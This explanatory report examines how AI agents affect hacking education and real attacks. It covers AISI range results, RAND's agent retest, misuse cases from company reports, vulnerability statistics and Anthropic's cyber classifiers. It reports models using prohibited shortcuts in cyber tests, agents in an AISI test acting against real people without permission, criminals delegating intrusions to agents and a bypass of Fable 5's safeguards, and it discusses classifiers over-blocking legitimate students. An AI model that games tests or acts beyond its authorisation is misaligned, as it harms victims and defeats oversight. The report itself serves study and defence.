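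Evaluators call a test "saturated" when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. To find a model's 80% horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing, but its longest task takes 12 hours. The sample is also small, because with six tasks, a model that would solve only 61% of all tasks of that length has a 5% chance of solving all six.

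Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines, are a harder test. AISI scores a model on both whether it finishes the attack and how many steps it completes. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens there, 40 times its limit for CTF tasks, and expects that many would do even better with more. A low score can therefore result from the token limit rather than from a lack of ability.

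A flag doesn't show how a model or a student got it, so evaluators who count only flags can't detect cheating. According to The Decoder, AISI checked five models for cheating in its cyber tests, and all five sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some of those shortcuts might work just as well in a real intrusion, where the test's rules don't apply.

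### Results at the end of 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. Exercises usually contain a weakness planted for the player to find. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones.

| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
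| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's planned twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

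The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network, but not how it would do on a different one. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the results seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

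AI companies publish their own tests too, increasingly on real software. The document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 lists five cyber evaluations, including one on the Firefox browser, alongside AISI's range tests. Opus 5 had improved at finding weaknesses but was far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so a single score for "hacking" would have hidden this difference. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, beat Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported.

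These tests can saturate as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests Anthropic uses. OpenAI also compares its models with a written threshold called Critical. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach that level.

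As recently as April 2025, Claude solved no challenges in the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest, one of the hardest there is, according to Anthropic. That June it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of a contest between technology companies and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still concluded that AI couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, as TechInformed reported. The range results show that this conclusion is out of date, at least for networks that nobody is defending.

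### The same exercises, with an agent

RAND's retest is the most useful result for thinking about novices because it reused the exercises from the human trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the human trial, almost nobody had finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot.

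The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to these capabilities. But RAND did not recruit novices and watch them use the agent, so the retest was not an uplift trial. A beginner might not notice that a process had hung. RAND also acknowledges that some people may find the installation daunting, though a chatbot can talk them through it.

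The retest replaced the trial's chatbots with an agent and also used newer models. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reviewed published tests and found that giving a model tools helped more than moving to the next generation of models. That suggests the switch from chatbot to agent explains much of RAND's result. This isn't a general rule, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both worked on Zero Energy without human help, and only the newer model ever succeeded.

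One model in the retest also continued from where a different model had stopped on the same target. This saved time and money, so the reported cost is slightly too low. It is also a warning for defenders, because an agent might similarly build on an earlier break-in that the owner never fully cleaned up.

### Nobody was defending

The retest used the same targets as the original trial, with no one defending them, and AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, have had no defenders either. On an unmonitored machine, an agent can make hundreds of clumsy attempts without consequences, any of which might get it detected on a monitored network.

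Defenders can use AI too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested agents in a live contest where they both attacked and defended. It found no significant advantage for attackers when defenders had to repair weaknesses without breaking the service. Both sides have much better models now, so the balance may have shifted in either direction. Still, a model's score against a passive target isn't enough to show whether AI favours attackers, because it leaves out what defenders can do with AI.

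Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, and AISI said in May that it was doing so. Such tests cost more, and their results are harder to compare because a model's score also depends on how good the defenders are.

The lack of defenders matters less when the real target is a small business with an old server that nobody has updated in years than when it is a bank with a security team. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

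### Delegating an attack instead of learning one

If an attacker can delegate the work, measuring the risk of an AI tutor takes a different comparison. The tutor adds only the success that its user couldn't have had by using the best agent available. With invented success rates for a novice attacker:

| Situation | Without a tutor | After months with a tutor | Added by the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
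| No agent available | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Agent available, neglected target | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Agent available, defended target | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

In the second row, the agent makes the tutor almost irrelevant, because someone who only wants to damage a neglected server has little reason to spend months with a tutor that answers questions with questions.

The third row is more speculative. If an agent often fails against a defended target, a trained person might recognise why and redirect it, much as a few expert hints lifted the best agent to first place in the contest Tang and colleagues studied. In that case, a tutor could still add real risk, but only through users patient enough to learn a good deal first. No study has measured how much training helps people direct an agent in an attack, so the 15 points could be far too high or too low.

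The argument also depends on agents being easy to get. Companies restrict their strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes a single model that the public gets only with strong cyber safeguards. If an agent refuses to attack a real system, its user's situation is closer to the first row of the table, where a tutor matters more.

Open-weight models weaken that barrier. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's model, whose weights the Chinese company released in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Users can also remove an open-weight model's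 safeguards.

Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore very probably solve the exercises that Claude Opus 4.6 solved for RAND. Large models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it. For attacks at the level of RAND's exercises, a tutor now adds little to what a determined novice can already get. For harder attacks, closed models are still some months ahead, and how much a tutor would add is more uncertain.

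### Three levels of autonomy in one contest

Students can delegate work to AI as easily as attackers can. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* describes a contest in the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India that allowed students to do this. In its main 2025 track, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. For each challenge, they could direct a chatbot themselves, leave everything to an agent, or combine the two.

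| How the team worked | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a chatbot | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| People and agent together | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The pattern fits RAND's results, but the groups are very small, and the best chatbot team solved more than either agent team. The paper's counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves by the 17 chatbot teams, an average of 3.2 each instead of 2.7. The paper acknowledges that more skilled teams may have been more likely to build an agent.

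The table also lists only the 22 of 38 teams that had at least one valid solution. If several of the other teams built agents, leaving them out would make agents look more dependable than they were.

The conversations between teams and chatbots are more informative about learning. GPT-5.2 sorted 48 of them by how much control the people kept, and classed 29 (60%) as "AI-dependent", meaning that the model led the problem-solving. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. In the seven classed as collaborative, people broke the problem into parts and checked ideas over about ten exchanges. Two human reviewers agreed with the model on 12 of the 15 conversations they checked, so the 60% is approximate.

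It may also overstate how much students depend on AI elsewhere, because this was a contest about using AI and the rules required teams to get their flags with its help. Still, participants mostly asked for the answer when they could have discussed the problem.

The organisers tried to reward more than flags, so solved challenges counted for 30% of the score, creativity for 50% and presentation for 20%. Teams also had to submit a complete record of their work, and the organisers threw out flags that didn't follow from it. In one rejected entry, the program worked through several correct steps and then printed a flag that someone had typed into it. A complete record shows where a flag came from but, according to the paper, doesn't measure learning. The organisers plan to add tests before and after future contests.

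### What does a contest measure now?

Organisers who don't plan for AI can be badly surprised. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a competition programme for students at the University of Warwick, asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The organisers said they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. Macaulay and colleagues later ran an AI agent on the contest's challenges as an experiment, and it solved twenty in under ten minutes.

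Hard contests have the same problem. In the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a prominent international contest, language models solved almost all the challenges on attacking compiled programs. At Insomni'hack, another contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three it missed were an eight-gigabyte challenge that organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and one that required persuading the organisers in person.

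Macaulay and colleagues also listed advanced cryptography among the subjects that remain too hard for AI, arguing that models can't create new mathematics. That argument was already doubtful when the paper came out in July 2026, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Contest designers would be unwise to rely on any particular subject staying too hard for AI.

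They argue that organisers should decide what a contest is for before deciding whether to allow AI. If it exists to rank people, AI makes the ranking meaningless unless everyone follows the same rules. If it exists to teach, the ranking matters less, and AI that explains things could be welcome. A contest with no stated purpose rewards whatever produces the most flags, which now means agents and the money to run them. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI at a single event.

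A ban on AI is easiest to enforce in person. Some national finals have supervisors and locked-down computers, but online qualifying rounds can't use them. One online event, RitzSec, banned around a hundred teams after it ended. Its organisers asked prize contenders for written explanations and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also looked for flags that a model may have made up, since people almost never do this. They treated unusually fast solutions only as a reason to investigate, which seems sensible because some people are that fast without AI.

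Players need a reason to enter a separate leaderboard for people who don't use AI, even if it sounds fairer than a ban. KalmarCTF had one with no prizes. A player interviewed for the paper said a similar division at another event drew little interest.

The interviews covered only three experienced players and organisers, so they can't show how common these opinions are. One player had meant to learn cryptography, but found that AI could do it all and decided there was no need. Another interviewee helped run an event for younger players with a model deliberately limited so that it could explain ideas but not find weaknesses or solve challenges. Many teams tried to get answers from it, failed and then lost interest in the challenge.

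That second account should worry designers of AI tutors, because the limited model was much like a tutor. If students arrive expecting AI to do the exercise, withholding answers may not lead them back to it. However, the account is one person's recollection of one event, and students in a graded course have more reason to persist.

AI also helped some newcomers get further than they could have alone. One occasional player was stuck on a challenge that restricted which characters an input could contain. An AI assistant identified the general type of problem and pointed towards an approach, but didn't produce the flag. The player said this gave them a foothold they had not had before. Macaulay and colleagues think such help widens access most for the same beginners who are most likely to mistake recognising an idea for being able to use it. That seems right, but they measured neither effect.

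### A class that had to explain its work

Every semester, students on the cybersecurity degree at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State enter the National Cyber League, an American contest with more than 8,000 individual players. In autumn 2024, the contest allowed them to use AI freely. A group of the students later concluded that someone could have finished in the top 500 by relying on AI for all the reasoning (Sugerman, Joseph and colleagues, 2026, *A Case Study for Combating Student Overuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

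Nineteen undergraduates then built their own contest, in which the campus stands for a company network and players have to walk into a building to get its challenges. The students could use as much AI as they liked, but every week they met in their professor's office and explained what they had made. The professor pressed anyone whose explanation was weak. Experienced students were expected to teach newcomers, one of whom had to look up what a Caesar cipher was before building a game about it.

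The students say the prospect of embarrassment in front of their friends was enough to make them learn the material. This is plausible, because AI can write an explanation in advance but can't answer a professor's follow-up question in the room. But the paper has no test scores or comparison group, and the students and their professor are the ones describing the benefits. The students also volunteered a lot of effort for an unusual project, so a compulsory course might not get the same result.

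Sugerman and colleagues think the approach could work for events across many universities. That would be difficult because a professor who can question nineteen students a week could not question nineteen hundred. Instructors of larger courses could question a sample of students or use recorded sessions like Arizona State's.

### Which skills still need practice?

Checking an agent's work is the strongest candidate for what students should still learn when AI can solve the exercises. Macaulay and colleagues describe an exercise in which an assistant reconstructed a ship's route from tracking data and confidently got it wrong. The player caught the mistake by calculating the distances by hand from the coordinates. A client who pays for a penetration test has no hidden flag to check the report against, so the tester has to know whether a reported weakness is real, how serious it is and how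 to fix it.

People who use agents also need to confine them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If that can happen at a government institute that specialises in such tests, it can happen to a student who gives an agent internet access and leaves it unattended. Authorisation used to be mainly a question of what students chose to do themselves. Hacking courses now also need to teach them to limit what an agent can access, monitor what it does and stop it in time.

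It is less clear how much students still need to practise the attacks themselves. Macaulay and colleagues argue that only people who have struggled through exercises by hand develop the instinct to notice when a model has gone wrong. A challenge designer they interviewed compares banning AI to banning calculators, but also worries that younger players skip the hours that build deep understanding. The calculator comparison works only partly, because calculators are almost never wrong, while today's agents still need someone to catch their errors.

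As agents make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Researchers could test the value of hand practice by having one group of students solve exercises mainly by hand and another mainly with agents, then asking both to review an agent's work that contains known errors. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to keep beginners' exercises even though an agent can solve them in minutes. Working through one still gives a student practice, though teachers can't treat the flag as proof that the student did the work.

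The challenge designer also described a contest format that a course could copy. Contestants work without AI for most of the event, then may use it for fewer points in a supervised final phase. In a course, students would attempt an exercise alone, then give it to an agent and compare its method with their own.

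## Have people used AI assistants to learn or carry out real attacks?

People have carried out real attacks with AI assistants, and in the best-documented cases they handed much of the work to AI agents. It is much less clear whether anyone has learned to hack from an AI and then attacked someone. No published case seems to involve a dedicated tutor like SENSAI.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on misuse they have detected. The first four cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The last comes from Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

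| Offender | Apparent skill without AI | Use of AI | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking activist | Unclear | Delegated much of the operation | Got inside at least 14 organisations and took political parties' member and donor records |
| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates | Trained, early in their careers | Delegated research and scouting | Took personal data on students and citizens |
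| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Experienced criminals | Delegated much of the theft | Took millions of payment card records and demanded ransoms |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Expert | Automated most stages | Stole email from governments and makers of drone parts |
| Attacker with a new exploit | Unclear | Help with one known step | Possibly none, because Google found the exploit |

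### From one step to a whole operation

The activist targeted 42 organisations in spring 2026, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. AI agents scouted targets and reviewed code, and Claude helped develop a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The activist also built a name-based search engine for people affiliated with a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of personal data.

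Anthropic presents this as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats. The campaign is impressive work for one person, but it doesn't show what the activist could do before using AI. Someone who can manage a team of agents and sustain a campaign for a month on stolen access keys probably isn't a beginner.

Of these offenders, the undergraduates most resemble students on a hacking course. They were studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. Their group targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one such project found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

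The ShinyHunters affiliates show how little an attacker may need to understand. They often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it work out the specifics. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Russian group already had the skills, so AI mainly helped it work faster. Its AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it when they detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the process. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

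The case Google reported involved a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely. It was the first such case Google had identified, according to the announcement of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). The attacker may also have used AI for other steps.

Attackers had already started delegating work to AI assistants in 2025. In August of that year, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of a series of extortion attacks. Claude analysed stolen financial data to decide how much ransom to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

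Other offenders used AI more modestly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes people adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information). In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported that attackers had become more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

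The companies give few details of how they first noticed each operation, perhaps because that would help the next attacker avoid detection. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it found them through automated safeguards and human investigations. Bans are less effective when attackers use stolen accounts. The activist's requests appeared to come from the legitimate owners of the stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to keys taken from their victims.

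### Did anyone learn to hack?

None of these accounts shows someone learning a skill from an AI and then using that skill in an attack without AI. The undergraduates may have studied with Claude too, but the report describes them using Claude to build and run their operation. Their degree and the internship probably taught them a good deal. If so, the case mainly shows that some people with legitimate security training misuse it, which was a risk of teaching hacking long before AI tutors existed.

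The lack of documented cases of attackers learning from AI assistants is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because learning is much harder to detect than an attack carried out by an agent. The AI provider can see the target and the stolen data when an agent runs commands against a company's servers. But if someone asks how a type of attack works, the conversation may look exactly like a student's, and if that person attacks a company by hand six months later, the provider won't see it.

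Threat reports could also miss misuse of dedicated tutors. SENSAI sends the model questions from many students, so the course's staff are probably better placed than OpenAI to notice that a student has a real target. The staff might deal with it privately, in which case no threat report would mention it.

Still, attackers delegating work to AI seems a more immediate problem than attackers learning from it, because several of these offenders left the details to an agent. In the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic concluded that high-risk offenders now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI and other tools into a working operation, rather than in technical skill. A tutor that asks questions about one practice exercise at a time doesn't teach much about organising an operation.

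That conclusion needs some caution, because high-risk offenders would naturally be good at orchestration if the company's definition of high risk already includes running attacks with little supervision. Building attack tools was also the most common use of AI among the 832 accounts, at 67.3%, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), so many offenders evidently still wanted help with particular technical tasks.

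### Why "it's for a course" proves little

Some offenders have presented their requests as exercises or authorised tests, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some presented them as professional security work. A stated purpose is weak evidence of intent because an attacker can easily give the same one a student would.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same technical question and ten of them are attackers. Half of the 990 honest users say they are asking for a course or an authorised test, and so do eight of the attackers. Of the 503 people who give such a reason, eight are attackers, or 1.6%, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. In this example, a user who gives such a reason is slightly more likely than average to be an attacker, but more than 98% of those who give one are telling the truth.

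A model that refuses everyone who gives this reason turns away 495 honest people to avoid helping eight attackers. Providers therefore need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a view of the practice machine or an identity check.

Genuine credentials can show that someone has a legitimate reason to ask about hacking in general, but they don't show that the person has permission to attack a particular system. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The undergraduates could presumably have proved that they were students.

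### What company reports leave out

Each AI company sees only what happens on its own services, and offenders often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation. A company might see a request for help with an email without learning that another company's agent carried out the break-in. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, perhaps nobody else sees what they do with it.

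Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. The four operations are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary offenders use AI. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but they include only banned accounts that the company had enough detail to assess thoroughly, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). People who asked a few questions and left are probably underrepresented.

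The reports also differ in what they cover. The case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns, and none is labelled as a computer intrusion. This doesn't show that ChatGPT users hack less than Claude users.

AI companies also have mixed incentives. A frightening case of misuse can make a model look powerful and its safety team look competent, while an embarrassing one might drive customers away. Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce how much these models can help an attacker. That may well be right, but outsiders can't rule out misuse that the company missed.

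Some of the harm is uncertain too. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but criminals demanding a ransom have good reason to exaggerate.

Nobody knows what these offenders would have done without AI, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The September 2026 report defines uplift as the extra harm caused with AI, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. It concludes that campaigns like the activist's would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement by investigators who saw the conversations, but they had no comparison group. RAND's trial had one but included no real attackers.

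The attackers mostly used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on devices whose owners hadn't installed updates. Without AI, the Russian group would almost certainly still have spied on Ukraine, though perhaps more slowly. The activist might have managed one or two break-ins, or none, instead of 14. AI probably made more difference to the activist, but the published evidence isn't enough to measure its effect in either case.

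### Twice as many recorded flaws

Public counts of software flaws offer a check on these stories because they don't depend on which cases an AI company publishes. By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). A separate count was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

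VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers had exploited was stable at about 1.4%, with 1,363 entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws for 2026. It is partly reassuring that most newly recorded flaws don't lead to known attacks. But the total number of flaws doubled, so a constant share means twice as many exploited ones. At 1.4%, that would be about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,370 of 97,664.

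The share may have changed from year to year, though. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers exploit in 2025, equal to about 1.8% of the number published that year. That count includes older flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*, only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1%, were exploited that year. So 1.4% is either a fall from 1.8% or a rise from 1%, depending on which figure is the right comparison.

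Other counts suggest that exploitation grew, but more slowly than discovery:

| Who counted | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, compared with previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Year to October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

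The VulnCheck row comes from The Next Web, the Talos row from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and the Google row from *Google* (Greig, 2026). The three organisations use different lists of exploited flaws, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Even VulnCheck's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. It logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. If the running total of 1,363 in November was counted the same way, the monthly rate has more than doubled since June. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the firm counted different things.

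Attackers don't seem especially likely to exploit flaws that AI found. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws, and 14 of them (1.3%) had been exploited. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), Poireault reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The figures are consistent with this, but they show whether AI found a flaw, not whether the attackers used AI.

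### What the 1.4% can't show

The share of flaws that are exploited would barely reflect the kind of misuse people worry hacking tutors could enable, because each flaw counts once, no matter how many attackers use it or how many victims they hit. If AI helped a thousand novices attack ten thousand small businesses through a flaw already on the list of exploited flaws, the share wouldn't change.

Many attacks don't involve a newly recorded flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, so they could have happened even in a year when attackers exploited no new flaws.

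The share also depends on the total number of registered flaws. More organisations can now register flaws, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, gives this as a reason never to divide one count by the other. AI may also raise the total by finding many minor flaws that no attacker would bother with, so the share could fall even if attacks increased.

Attackers also take time to exploit flaws. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen's article. Attackers may therefore yet exploit many flaws published that autumn, which would make the November share too low.

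Someone also has to notice the attack. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a widely used medical records system, and in 23 days recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight of the program's flaws. Baines reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) that none of OpenEMR's flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's own list included all eight, but it might not have without the decoys.

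The speed of exploitation may be a better warning sign than the share. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published repairs and work out how to attack systems that haven't installed them. They have no proof of this, and the delay could have shortened for other reasons. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week, so an owner who takes a month to install updates would have been exposed to all six.

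## What do AI companies' rules allow learners to do?

AI companies' usage policies generally allow people to practise hacking on systems they have permission to attack, but a learner who follows the policy may still find that the AI won't help. This is because companies also use technical safeguards to limit what the system will answer. These include refusals trained into the model and safety classifiers, which are filters separate from the model.

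The policy depends mainly on whether the user has permission, which a classifier usually can't check. The classifier can therefore block a student who is following the policy and allow every question from a criminal who is breaking it, as long as the criminal asks only textbook questions.

### What Anthropic's policy permits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorisation. It exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, provided the work is legal. Exercises on a course platform fit this exemption easily.

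The policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, so it would apply to students using a tutor built on Claude. Users may not submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution, so if a course bans AI, a student who hands in a flag that Claude found breaks Anthropic's rules as well as the teacher's. Users also may not deliberately bypass the safeguards without Anthropic's authorisation, even to get an answer to a harmless question that was blocked.

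Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban people who break the policy, but it says that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

### Four categories of request

The clearest account of what a safeguard blocks is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The US government imposed export controls after someone found a way around the model's safeguards. The model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic then published the four categories it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

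| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Hacking, penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a container | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
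| Benign use | Education and certifications, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A hacking course falls into two of these categories, since education counts as benign and hacking as high-risk. Anthropic doesn't explain which category applies when a request fits both, and its lists don't mention CTF exercises. The placements below are therefore an interpretation. They use the web exercise from the start of the report.

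| Student's question | Closest category | Likely result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it dangerous for a web page to act on whatever a visitor types? | Benign | An answer |
| Here is the practice site's code. Where is the mistake? | Low-risk dual use | An answer or a block |
| Write the input that makes the site give me the flag. | High-risk dual use | A block |

The usage policy permits all three questions when they concern a practice machine. A tutor like SENSAI is supposed to turn down the third, so the classifier would sometimes block a question that the tutor should refuse anyway.

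It would probably also stop some questions that a good tutor should answer. In about a third of the queries to SENSAI, students wanted to check or fix their own work. Anthropic counts debugging as benign and writing exploits as high-risk, so a student who asks why a nearly correct exploit fails may well be blocked. Anthropic also counts container escapes as high-risk, though Arizona State gives extra credit for reporting a way out of the practice container.

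Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do high-risk work every day, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It expects to keep blocking requests for this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting in good faith.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow, and calls these the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for earlier models.

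The reason for having a margin is that no classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. A company has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 questions about security, of which 100 are harmful. With invented numbers:

| Margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 of 100 | 100 of 9,900 |
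| Large | 98 of 100 | 1,500 of 9,900 |

The larger margin blocks 18 more harmful requests and 1,400 more harmless ones, or about 78 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That could still be worthwhile if a harmful answer might help someone shut down a hospital and a wrong block delays a student by ten minutes. It is much less worthwhile if the person making the harmful request can get the same answer from another model.

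Anthropic treats a request to find a security flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models couldn't easily find that flaw. Most flaws in beginners' exercises should therefore count as low-risk, and more flaws will as other companies' models improve.

The same idea appears in Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding it before anyone else knew about it would have been a serious problem, but the same trick would score 0 today because every scanner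 detects the flaw.

On that scale, getting a model to solve a textbook exercise would probably score 0 as well. It would still break the usage policy.

### What happens after a block

When Fable blocks a learner's request, a weaker model often answers it instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the Claude apps automatically pass blocked cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

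The weaker model, Opus 4.8, is capable enough for most coursework. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, solved every exercise in RAND's retest, so Opus 4.8 can very probably help with similar ones when its own safeguards allow it. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are meant to keep people from using the abilities of Mythos, the restricted version of the same model. They limit students' access to basic hacking knowledge much less than access to those abilities.

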